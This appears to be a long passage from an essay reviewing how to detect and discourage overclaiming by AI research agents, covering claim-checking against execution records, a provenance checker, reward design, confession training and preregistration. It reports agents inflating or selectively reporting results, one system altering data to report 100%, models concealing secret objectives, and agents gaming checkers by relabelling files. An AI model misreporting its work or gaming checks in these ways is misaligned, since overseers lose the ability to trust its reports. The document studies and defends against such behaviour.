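P(scheming | five clean results) = 0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9)

where m is the chance that all five studies miss scheming. With m = 0.00032, the answer is about 0.004%. With m = 0.1, it is about 1.1%. A developer might reasonably release a model at the first figure and hold it back at the second.

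Overclaiming in the individual studies would make things worse. If each report gives its error rate as 10% when it is really 20%, an assessor who multiplies the five rates will get a result 32 times too small, even when the errors are independent. A single failed study also deserves attention. If the model turns out to be scheming and an audit finds that one study missed it, the chance that the labels were bad rises from 10% to 50%, and the other four studies become much less reassuring.

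The 10% figure is made up, and real studies would probably have several partly shared flaws instead of one that invalidates them all. A flaw in only three of the five would do less damage. But whatever the numbers, when many studies agree, the chance that they are all wrong is at least as large as the chance of a flaw that would make them all wrong.

### How far the replies go

An optimist could reply that many alignment problems are well defined enough to score. Chen and colleagues argue this about their own study, where a method's success is measured on benchmarks chosen in advance. The argument applies to a useful share of alignment research, including training known failures out of models, improving detectors on examples with reliable labels, and writing code for experiments. An agent cannot raise its score in such work by exaggerating its method, provided the score is hard to game.

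Scoring doesn't cover the choice of benchmark or what a good score implies about a model in real use, and it can't help with failures nobody has noticed yet. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train agents for this less clear-cut work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, similarly argues that agents could do a huge amount of experimental work on better ways to evaluate research. If so, success on the problems that can be scored would make the others easier.

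That may well happen, but it depends on skills carrying over from one kind of work to the other. In a LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay, a participant considers that even ordinary science may rely heavily on conceptual work, such as asking whether an experiment measures what it should. In that case, training on experimental results alone would produce good AI scientists only by luck. The participant adds that companies would then have a commercial reason to make AI better at conceptual work, which would also help alignment research.

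Retesting methods on new models is another good safeguard. It works best for training methods and detection tools, because other researchers can run them on a model the agents never used. The production trial with Claude Sonnet 4 did this, which stopped anyone from assuming that a promising method would transfer. Retesting would also catch many overly broad claims, such as the invented report's claim that its probe "detects deception in language models".

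However, a retest with the same flawed measure may repeat the error. If the five studies all used the same bad labels to test a second model, they could all be wrong again, so researchers would need a different measure as well as a different model. The most important claim is that a model more capable than any before it will behave well when it has a real opportunity to do harm, and nobody can retest that claim in advance.

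Human researchers also overclaim. They put spin on clinical trials and overgeneralise from experiments on sandbagging, and the exaggerations about the two Anthropic studies came from human-run organisations. This point applies to every part of alignment research, including the broad judgments that no benchmark can settle. Automated research should therefore be compared with the research people would otherwise produce, which also contains undetected errors and shared assumptions.

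Bowkis and colleagues accept this and argue only that agents' errors will be harder to find. They could be wrong, since agents can leave much fuller records of their work than most human researchers do. But the history of human science offers little reassurance for an overall safety assessment, because scientists have often discovered mistakes only after people had acted on them, and agents may produce research too quickly for that kind of correction to keep up.

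Developers may learn to distrust research by agents. If they do, the main harm from overclaiming could be wasted effort, because even good results would have little influence. This is a reasonable prediction for individual papers, but distrust only partly solves the problem of combining them. Suppose a sceptical assessor doubles the error rate they assume for each of the five studies, from 20% to 40%, but still treats the studies as independent. They would then estimate the chance that all five are wrong as 0.4⁵, or about 1%, when the true figure is 10%. To allow for the shared flaw, the assessor would have to discount the five studies as a group.

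## Checking claims against the evidence

An evaluator with access to the agents' execution records can often do better by checking each report's claims than by discounting a whole group of studies. The evaluator extracts each claim from the report, classifies it, finds the relevant evidence in the execution record and compares the two. The evaluator then reruns the most important experiments and refers anything still unsettled to a person. Researchers have tested several of these steps, mostly one at a time.

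### The probe report, step by step

The invented report on the deception probe claims that the agent inspected all 400 transcripts, that the detection rate was 92%, and that the method "detects deception in language models". The evaluator should extract each claim without changing its confidence, scope or qualifications, as Singha Roy and colleagues do with the conclusions of research reports. A loose paraphrase could add or remove a hedge.

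The next step is to classify the claims, because different types need different evidence. The claim about the transcripts describes work done, the 92% figure is a numerical claim, and the last claim is about scope. A report might also include an interpretation of its results, such as the claim that the probe works because the model represents its own intention to deceive.

The evaluator checks the claim about work against the agent's tool calls, which show that the agent opened 250 transcripts, so the claim is false. OverclaimBench tests file reviews in much the same way. To check the number, the evaluator finds the result file containing 0.92 and confirms that it records the detection rate for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the number passes. As for scope, the claim covers all language models, but the record shows tests on two.

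These comparisons catch two of the report's three faults. They miss the omitted 61%, because the report makes no claim about the second model. To find it, the evaluator has to list the main results in the record and check whether the report mentions them. The same check would also reveal if an agent had run an experiment ten times and reported only the best score.

Current models may not be very good at this. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code, and the best of 22 models found only 46.7% of them. Models were best at noticing when the code lacked a step that the paper described, and worst at noticing when the paper left out something important in the code. Code is full of details that no paper needs to mention, so the model has to decide which omissions matter. An agent's logs present the same difficulty, since the 61% may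 be one of hundreds of results in them.

Rerunning everything would take a lot of compute, so the evaluator should focus on the results the conclusion depends on. Running the saved probe on the saved transcripts again takes little compute and would show whether the agent miscopied the 92% figure. Running it on honest answers would supply the missing false-alarm rate, and running it on a third model would test the claim about scope. But rerunning the agent's code will repeat any mistakes in it, so it may be worth reimplementing the central result from scratch.

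A person would then have to settle what remains, including whether the answers labelled deceptive really were deceptive.

### How much the execution record helps

Most reviewers see only the finished paper. To find out what they miss, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, asked a language model whether each of a set of projects by two automated research systems contained a particular fault, such as training on the test data or reporting only favourable results. Half of the projects contained the fault in question. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. The、additional material raised the share of selective reporting cases it caught from 32% to 67%, with almost no increase in false alarms for that fault.

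This accuracy would be less impressive in ordinary use, because even with the logs the model flagged 30% of the sound projects. If ten of 100 projects had the fault, the model would catch about eight and wrongly flag 27 others. The model was a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, though, and a current one would probably do better.

Another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how misleading a paper can be without the record of the work behind it. They gave the systems data in which they had flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a legitimate method should score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had cut down the data or generated its own, and its papers did not always disclose this.

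### Real numbers in the wrong place

A full record is hard to use because an agent's files may contain thousands of numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*. They set aside 45 as settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result and found no source for six. The remaining 47 numbers appeared in the files only as values of something else. After weighting the sample to represent all the claims in those papers, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run.

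A tired person might easily make some of these mix-ups. One agent gave a standard deviation from a different experiment as its method's error. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in its files was a running time in seconds.

Searching the files for a number is the obvious automatic test, but it misses most unsupported numbers. It found a match for 88% of the numbers that researchers had altered to make them wrong. It also accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another, though these results are less telling because a misattributed number exists somewhere in the files almost by definition.

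#### The provenance checker

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that tests whether a number comes from the result the paper describes. It uses no language model. It first finds every stored value that rounds to the reported one, looking only at files of machine-written results and ignoring bulk data. Then it compares the words around the number in the paper with the words in the stored value's label and file path:

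score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

C is the set of meaningful words around the claim, E is the set around the stored value, and vertical bars denote the number of words in a set. The numerator is the number of words the two sets share, and the denominator penalises long, generic labels that overlap with many claims.

Suppose that C for the invented 92% contains "probe", "flagged", "deceptive", "answers", "8b" and "model", and that the stored value is labeled "probe, 8b, deceptive, recall". The two sets share three words and have seven different words in total, so the score is 3/(√7 × √6), or about 0.46.

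The checker next repeats the search with ten decoys, nearby values that the paper did not report. For 92%, these are the other even numbers from 82% to 102%. If 90% fits the files as well as 92% does, the match may be a coincidence. The checker certifies a number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

The researchers fixed these thresholds before they labelled any claims, so they could not choose thresholds to suit the labels. They made one correction during labelling, when they noticed that the checker was treating the text of the agent's own paper as evidence, so a paper's claims could have counted as evidence for themselves.

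The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable to the right source (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). For papers that the researchers sampled after settling the rules, it was right about 27 of 29. But it certified only about 23% of all claims.

The checker was just as accurate when it compared words without using the decoys, and it covered more claims. It accepted 103 numbers this way, of which 95 were traceable. The decoys did cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker accepted from 18.9% to 1.3%, which would matter if agents started inventing numbers.

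The formula is worse at telling two nearly identical experiments apart than at rejecting a running time. If the agent in the probe example had printed 92% as the detection rate for the second model, the word "second" would replace "8b" in C, and the score would fall to 2/(√8 × √6), or about 0.29. That is still well above 0.12, so the checker would certify the wrong number unless a decoy fit as well.

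#### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

In a typical paper from the study, the checker certifies 23 of every 100 numerical claims and leaves 77 uncertified. From the later sample, the researchers estimate that 57% of uncertified claims were traceable, which would be 44 of the 77. The other 33 would lack support. An evaluator who treated every uncertified claim as false would wrongly reject 44 traceable claims while catching 33 unsupported ones. With the earlier sample's estimate of 72%, the evaluator would wrongly reject 55 and catch 22.

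The checker sometimes misses a good claim when a sentence reports several results, because many of the words are unrelated to the result being checked and lower the score. It also misses some claims about dense tables of similar results, where a decoy may fit as well as the true value.

The share of an agent's numbers that the checker certifies is also a poor basis for ranking agents. That share averaged 76% for GPT-6 Astra (in only four papers), 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and between 8% and 17% for the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the gap reflects how traceable the numbers are, because the checker certified 50% of the traceable claims in their labelled sample for Sol and 49% for the other agents. But they deliberately drew about 40% of the sample from certified claims, which would bring these two figures closer together even if the rates across all traceable claims differed.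 Some agents may have higher shares simply because they label their files in a way that suits the checker.

#### Adding a language model

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 each claim along with the three best-matching stored values and asked whether the claim's number was traceable. It recognised far more of the traceable claims than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, compared with seven for the checker.

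This makes the language model look less trustworthy than it was, because it accepted more claims of every kind. On the 129 claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods were right about 89% of the numbers they accepted. The published totals for these claims imply the following breakdown:

| Who accepted the number | Claims | Traceable to the right source |
|---|---|---|
| Checker and language model | 52 | 51 |
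| Language model only | 50 | 40 |
| Checker only | 5 | 0 |
| Neither | 22 | 3 |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review. The table suggests that the language model should recheck the certified numbers too, since it rejected five of the six that the checker wrongly certified. Five cases are not many, but rechecking would take little extra work. A person could then concentrate on the claims that only one method accepted or that both rejected. These claims would make up a larger share of an ordinary paper than of this sample, which contains unusually many certified claims.

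A language model's verdict on a whole paper is less dependable. In the regrading by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers and GPT-6 Astra passed only six. Each judge was very consistent when it graded the same paper again, so random variation does not explain the difference. The researchers did not settle which judge was right, and the two judges ran in different software. A pass rate therefore means little unless readers know which judge produced it.

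### Matching claims to tables and figures

When a paper comes without its logs, an evaluator can still check its claims against its tables and figures. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tests this skill. Annotators took claims from published papers and altered the relevant table or figure so that it no longer supported the claim. A system earned credit on the main measure only if it judged the claim correctly against both the original and the altered version.

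The two leading teams scored 98.1%, but their systems exploited the fact that one version in each pair had to be wrong. The best system that judged each version separately scored 73.8%. The gap is smaller on ordinary accuracy, which gives credit for each correct answer. On that measure, the top system scored 98.0% and the best one that judged separately scored 86.5%. The scores for judging separately are the relevant ones for an evaluator, who has no altered copy for comparison.

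Even 86.5% may be too high an estimate for overclaiming, because the annotators set aside claims with subjective terms such as "large margin". A correct verdict can also rest on poor reasoning. *Table-Text Alignment* (2025) found that models often judged a claim correctly but failed to identify the table cells that supported it. An evaluator could require models to cite the supporting cells, and could reject any verdict that cites the wrong ones.

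In all of these tests, someone had already chosen the claim to check. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead asked six models to review 31 full manuscripts, each with a real contradiction between a figure or table and the text. The reviews mentioned the flawed item 60.6% of the time but identified the contradiction only 3.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 37 of the 47 successes. In a later run, telling the models which figure to look at, without saying that anything was wrong, raised the rate from 4.3% to 20.4%.

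Even these low rates may be too high. When two of the researchers checked 19 of the reviews that the AI graders had accepted, both agreed with the graders on only ten. Still, the experiment is a good reason to extract claims one by one, because a model given a whole paper and a general request to review it may never check the relevant claim.

### Finding errors in whole papers

Other researchers have tested whether AI reviewers find serious errors without a list of claims to check. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted mathematical errors, false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experiments in papers from eight fields. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers that each contained one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. Teo and colleagues tested their own review system on real errors as well as planted contradictions. These are the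 best results in each test:

| Test | What the system had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four kinds of planted error | 71.6% |
| Teo and colleagues | Planted contradictions of a paper's main claims | Over 70% |
| *ProReviewer* | Planted errors in findings, results or conclusions | 27% |
| Teo and colleagues | Real errors in withdrawn papers | 16–26% |

The tests used different models and papers, so the differences between rows don't show which system is best. The gap between the two results from Teo and colleagues is more informative, because one system produced both. Subject matter may explain part of the gap, since the withdrawn papers came mainly from theoretical mathematics and physics. The stated reasons for withdrawal were also sometimes vague, which made a match hard to recognise. (The higher figure, 26%, counts reviews that raised a similar concern.)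 But planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch natural errors.

Using several models catches more errors. Together, the six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested found 83.3% of the planted errors. It also leaves more comments to read, and the best single model already averaged 19 per paper on a set of machine-learning papers. Users of the public version complained most about false positives and trivial criticisms.

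A system may also find an error and fail to report it. The reviewer in *ProReviewer* recorded some errors in its working notes but left them out of its final review. An evaluator should therefore keep the notes.

It is fairer to compare these systems with human reviewers than with a perfect reviewer. In *PRISM* (2026), an AI system called Reviewer2 identified 64.4% of a pool of critical flaws, while human reviews identified 31.1%. People may leave out flaws they have noticed to focus on the most important ones. Even so, an AI reviewer that misses many errors could be a useful addition to human review.

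### Scope and interpretation

An execution record can show that a claim about scope is untested, but not how far the result extends. The record of the invented study doesn't show whether the probe would work on a third model. That depends on how similar the models are, and experts could reasonably disagree.

The evaluator can still make the question more specific. For each claim about scope, a model could list the systems, tasks and conditions the claim covers next to those the agent tested. This seems more promising than asking a model to rate overclaiming from 1 to 10, since Qiu found that such ratings hardly varied between papers. A second model could search for evidence against the claim, as Singha Roy and colleagues' "skeptic" agent does in cited documents. With the execution record of the probe study to search, it would have a good chance of finding the 61%.

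Interpretation is harder because the evaluator has to judge whether the experiment could support the conclusion. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Tampered ML*, with automated alignment research in mind. They took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw, typically changing only 2% of the text. A model read each pair in both orders and had to choose the sounder design each time.

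Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. This probably understates its ability, because the researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy, and their human checks suggest that about 14% of the remaining pairs were invalid. But an evaluator normally sees a single design without a sound version to compare it with, and the results on tables and figures suggest that this is considerably harder.

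Models sometimes preferred a flawed design because it was more specific, followed common practice or openly disclosed the flaw. In one case, a model favoured a design that leaked information it should have withheld, partly because the leak was "explicitly disclosed". Disclosing a flaw makes a report more honest, but it does not fix the experiment. An AI evaluator that would catch a false number could therefore still accept a bad method if the report described it openly and in detail.

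### Accurate reports of poor measurements

Suppose the agent corrects every fault in the probe report. It gives both detection rates, admits that it inspected only 250 transcripts and limits its claims to the two models. The numbers match the right files, and a rerun produces 92% again. But suppose also that all the deceptive answers came from models that were told to play a liar. The probe may have learned to detect role-play, and it might miss a model that lies without being told to.

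Checking the report against the record would not reveal this flaw, because the report is accurate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say their checker can likewise certify a number from a flawed experiment. Ebadian and colleagues include this kind of flaw in their test as "measurement mismatch", where a researcher correctly computes a measure that doesn't fit the claim.

Having models play honest characters as well as liars would be a better test than more reruns on the same transcripts, which would only make the 92% look more secure. If the probe flagged both kinds of character about equally often, it would be detecting acting rather than deception. If it flagged only the liars, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the probe can detect a model that deceives without being told to. Testing that would require examples of such deception that researchers could label with confidence, and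 Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have them.

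## Rewarding accurate claims and penalising inflated ones

Checking a report protects the people who read it, but it will change how agents write only if accurate reports are rewarded more than inflated ones. Penalising inflated claims is the obvious way to do this, but it works only when the checks are fairly good.

### How large a penalty must be

Suppose that inflating a report raises its reward by g. An evaluator catches an inflated report with probability p and wrongly flags an honest one with probability f, and every flagged report loses L. Inflating then changes the expected reward by g − pL, and honesty changes it by −fL. If p is greater than f, honesty pays better when

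L > g/(p − f)

With g = 0.3, p = 0.25 and f = 0.05, the penalty must exceed 1.5, five times what the agent gains by inflating.

Weak detection quickly makes this unworkable. The penalty must exceed 6 if p falls to 0.10, or if p stays at 0.25 but f rises to 0.20. In the second case, honest reports would lose 1.2 on average, four times the gain from inflating. If the evaluator flags honest and inflated reports equally often, no penalty deters inflation. If it flags honest reports more often, penalties encourage inflation. An evaluator that flags strong wording could do this, because an honest account of a striking result may use stronger wording than an inflated account of a dull one.

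An agent must also gain more from submitting an honest report than from submitting nothing. If the report earns a reward of 1 but loses an average of 1.2 to false alarms, the agent does better by not submitting it. Something similar may have happened in *HACKTRACE* (2026), where researchers penalised models for suspected cheating while training them to write code. Under one penalty, based on the models' self-reports, some models stopped producing solutions. The researchers consider this consistent with a penalty on honest code that exceeded the reward for passing. It did not happen when they refitted the cheating detector on more complete labels.

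The AI reviewers described earlier scored assertive claims of novelty 0.54 points higher than cautious ones. With p = 0.25 and f = 0.05, a conference would have to deduct more than 2.7 points from each flagged paper to outweigh that advantage. Few conferences would deduct that much based on a checker that misses three out of four inflated papers.

### Paying for claims that a checker can confirm

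Penalties can't deter claims that nobody can check. For example, a test can prove that a program has a bug, but passing a set of tests doesn't prove that the program is correct. If an AI system is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no bug, it will also be rewarded when the tests miss one.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how to make honesty pay in this situation. They paid code models b for answering "correct", without checking, and r for answering "buggy" with an input on which the program really failed. If a model finds such an input with probability s when it tries, reporting bugs should pay better on buggy programs when

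s × r/b > 1

One of Bottman and Oblomkov's models succeeded 73.5% of the time before this training, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b. They tested the rule in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and maths problems where the model could say "I don't know". Honesty did not collapse in any run above the threshold. Some runs slightly below it also stayed honest, because the models got better at finding evidence during training.

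Setting the reward too high caused a different problem. When s × r/b was 3, both code models labelled about half of the correct programs as buggy. At 2, they classified correct programs about as accurately as before training. A developer who wants agents to report flaws therefore has to watch for invented flaws too. These were small models on simple tasks, and the right reward for research reports could be quite different.

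### Scoring stated confidence

Many research claims are uncertain, so scoring the probability someone assigns to a claim makes more sense than labelling the claim honest or inflated. Under a proper scoring rule, people get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The best-known such rule is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

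Suppose a result has a 60% chance of replicating. The expected loss for stating q is

0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)²

Stating 95% gives a loss of 0.3625, while stating 60% gives the lowest possible loss, 0.24. Stating 25% also gives 0.3625, so the rule, unlike a penalty on bold wording, penalises understatement as heavily as overstatement.

Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being correct. If the scoring rule used the absolute difference between stated confidence and outcome instead of the squared one, stating 60% would give an expected loss of 0.48 and stating 100% would give only 0.40, so the rule would reward overclaiming. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) criticises an earlier training method for using a smoothed version of this difference, which is not a proper scoring rule.

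Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions and state its confidence. Their reward was

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is necessary because a model trained on the Brier loss alone could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, an answer that has a probability t of being correct earns an average of t² when the model states its confidence honestly, so the model does best to give its most probable answer.

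Not every proper scoring rule works here. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier loss, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues compared their reward with an ordinary one based only on whether answers are correct. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

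| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, calibration reward | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions about several passages | The same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
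| Maths | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The new reward made the models much better calibrated with little change in accuracy, although a calibration error of 0.21 or 0.25 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The HotpotQA model's answers grew from 92 tokens (pieces of words) to 249 on average, mostly because it wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, they averaged 113 tokens and the calibration error was 0.09. A maths variant that was first trained on examples of such analysis was better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%.

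Researchers have since built on this reward. For example, *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the correctness and Brier terms and adds a second confidence estimate, which the model gives for its reasoning.

These experiments used questions with known answers. To apply the idea to research, an evaluator could ask an agent for the probability that its probe will catch at least 80% of deceptive answers from a third model, then run the probe and score the forecast. The evaluator would only need to run a random sample of these tests, because an agent that doesn't know which forecasts will count still does best by reporting all of them honestly.

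The evaluator should choose the questions, because an agent that could choose its own would fill its paper with safe, trivial claims. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a claim with a 95% chance of being true receives about 0.90 on average, and one with a 60% chance receives 0.36.

### Rewarding admissions separately

Training that penalises a model for what it confesses will teach it not to confess. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI tried to avoid this in its December 2025 work on confessions. OpenAI trained models to write a confession after the main answer, and rewarded the confession's honesty separately from task performance. The confessions left out little of the models' misbehaviour.

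In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a simpler method. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, correctly or incorrectly, and then truthfully said which. They then gave the model longer tasks with a second objective, such as getting a user's email address, and told it to keep that objective secret.

When the researchers asked the original model about secret objectives, it always denied having one. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it when it had one, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had none. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0 to 0.98. It is impressive that training on plain factual mistakes carried over so far. But the model only had to repeat objectives that the researchers had written into its instructions, and an agent that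 overclaims out of habit has no such text to repeat.

The training did not make the model behave better, as it completed the secret objectives about as often as before. Li, Phuong and Tan had also trained it to give some wrong answers. *Split Personality Training* raises the related concern that honesty training on a model's ordinary weights could reduce its performance. The method it proposes puts the honest persona in a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model does its main work.

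A research agent's confession that it opened only 250 transcripts would help readers only if it appeared with the paper. Confessions also can't reveal mistakes the agent never noticed. Claude Fable 5, for example, checked its experiments against the wrong list and would presumably have confessed to nothing.

### Training against a checker

An agent trained on a checker's verdicts may learn to satisfy the checker without becoming more accurate. The provenance checker described earlier compares the words around a number with the labels in the agent's files. An agent could raise its score by copying those labels into its sentences, or make a wrong number pass by labelling the file to match the claim. If the checker looks for omitted results, an agent might learn not to save disappointing ones.

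The o3 experiments give some reason to worry about this. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader, so that honesty may not extend to claims the grader can't check.

Developers can test whether an agent has only learned to pass the training checker by keeping a second, different check out of training. Suppose the share of claims that pass the training checker rises from 50% to 90%, but human auditors who trace a random sample still find support for only 60%. The agent has then mostly learned to pass the checker. Once developers use the second check to choose between agents, they are selecting for agents that pass it too, so they would need to replace it from time to time.

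Rewarding outcomes such as successful replication is harder to exploit than rewarding a well-documented report, but it can still fail. If the replication uses the same bad labels as the original study, a scoring rule will train the agent to predict those labels.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Journals can remove much of the incentive to inflate results by accepting studies before the results are known. For a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods for review, and the journal promises to publish the results, whatever they are, if the researchers follow the plan. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports.

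Some of this gap may arise because researchers use registered reports to test riskier ideas. An early version of the format allows a comparison in parapsychology, where most scientists doubt that the effects exist. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 parapsychology papers, found significant results in 28.4% of the tests in ordinary papers and 8.4% of those in registered ones. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 4.0% to 16.8%, which includes the 5% that chance alone would produce at the usual threshold.

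Preregistration, in which researchers publicly record a plan without a promise of publication, works less reliably. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. Preregistered studies showed about as much sign of p-hacking as others, unless they also had a complete analysis plan. A vague plan leaves researchers free to choose whichever analysis looks best.

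#### Tests with AI systems

In *CONFIRM*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested locked analysis plans with agents that analyse brain scans. The agent writes a plan that specifies the effect, the data, the adjustments and the standard for success. The system locks the plan before the agent sees any results, and ordinary code then runs the analysis. Fixed rules check for problems such as multiple tests, differences between scanners and failure to replicate, and determine whether the agent may report the finding.

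The researchers tested this on 150 deliberately flawed claims. Their system accepted at most 3% of them, depending on how strict the standard was, while four other methods accepted between 23% and 38%. Language-model judges often accepted claims distorted by differences between scanning sites, even when the evidence they were given included those differences.

The comparison favours the system because its rules test for the same kinds of flaw that the researchers planted. Under its strictest standard, the system also withheld 59% of the claims that published research supports. Most of these claims failed to replicate in the second dataset. Some of the published findings may therefore be wrong, but a true effect can also fail to replicate in a small or different sample. A developer who adopted this standard would avoid many false findings but probably lose some real ones.

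Preregistering a plan is less useful if an agent can secretly try the experiment first. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran a simulation covering 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show the human bias called anchoring. Depending on which version a researcher chose, the result ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose which prompts and models they tried before registering. When the researcher is an AI agent, an evaluator could check that disclosure against the agent's execution record.

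In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers who use a language model to label data register their prompts and settings, then run the study on the next suitable model to be released. They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models had to identify AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which people had presumably written. In the other, models had to judge which of two days' meals had fewer calories, although neither day tended to have fewer.

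When a setup produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the meals. In a preregistered test on a new model, six of seven false effects disappeared.

The result for meals is weaker than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. If the model answered at random, this would happen about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of false effects would disappear on the next model by chance. The result for reviews doesn't have this problem, since a model that labels well should find almost no AI-written text.

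The method suits alignment studies that use a language model to label transcripts. It is less useful for studies of one particular model, because the next model may really behave differently.

### The order of review and the choice of reviewer

A reviewer could judge a paper's methods and results before seeing the abstract, so that bold framing can't influence that judgment. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study that used this order. In it, 353 researchers rated registered reports and similar ordinary papers, reading the introduction and methods first, then the results, and the title and abstract last. On average, they rated the registered reports higher on all 19 criteria, including the rigour of the methods.

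The study can't show whether the order helped, because reviewers read both kinds of paper in the same order. Researchers could easily test this with AI reviewers by giving the bold and cautious rewrites from the earlier experiment to one group in full and to another in stages, then checking whether reading in stages shrinks the gap in scores. The introduction and discussion can contain bold framing too, so the staged version should probably start with only the methods and results.

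Using different models to write and review is another simple precaution, in case models favour their own style. The evidence for this bias in peer review is mixed. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above comparable human ones. When people judged the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, they preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI one in 33.3%. But the AI reviewers were most likely to be wrong on pairs chosen for such extreme gaps.

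*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from real conferences. Compared with other reviews, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers disappeared once the researchers accounted for paper quality, because AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient towards weak papers in general and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

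Neither study isolates the effect of having the same model write and review a paper. A second model from another company is still worth using, but it may well share the preference for boldness that most AI reviewers showed in the rewriting experiment.

### Paying for replications and null results

Replication makes penalties more effective because it catches inflated claims that a first check missed. In the original example, p = 0.25, f = 0.05 and the minimum penalty is 1.5. The evaluator could also replicate a random tenth of the reports. If replication exposes 80% of the inflated reports it covers and wrongly discredits 10% of the honest ones, independently of the first check, p rises to 0.31, f rises to about 0.06, and the minimum penalty falls to about 1.2. Replicating every report would reduce it to about 0.4.

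Agents will attempt replications only if they are rewarded for it, and the reward should be the same whether or not the original result is confirmed. If only failed replications are rewarded, agents will have an incentive to find failures that aren't there, much like the code models that called correct programs buggy.

Null results need similar treatment. The agents that Epoch asked to beat a score kept rerunning their experiments and reporting the best result. An evaluator could instead reward a well-designed test whatever it finds, as registered reports do. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI systems register their hypotheses publicly and that journals accept negative results, but it does not test this experimentally. Agents can also produce null results with very little effort by running weak studies, so the evaluator would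 have to judge whether each test could have detected the effect.

### The risk of underclaiming

Efforts to discourage inflated claims can also go too far. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that language researchers tired of hype had begun to understate what AI systems could do. Some cited failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. In a random sample of ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference, none studied a model newer than summer 2019. Five studied only BERT, which did slightly worse than chance on a common-sense test where a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%.

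Bowman also criticised the use of test sets made up of questions that a particular model had already got wrong. That model will score zero by design, however good it is, so the score doesn't measure its overall ability.

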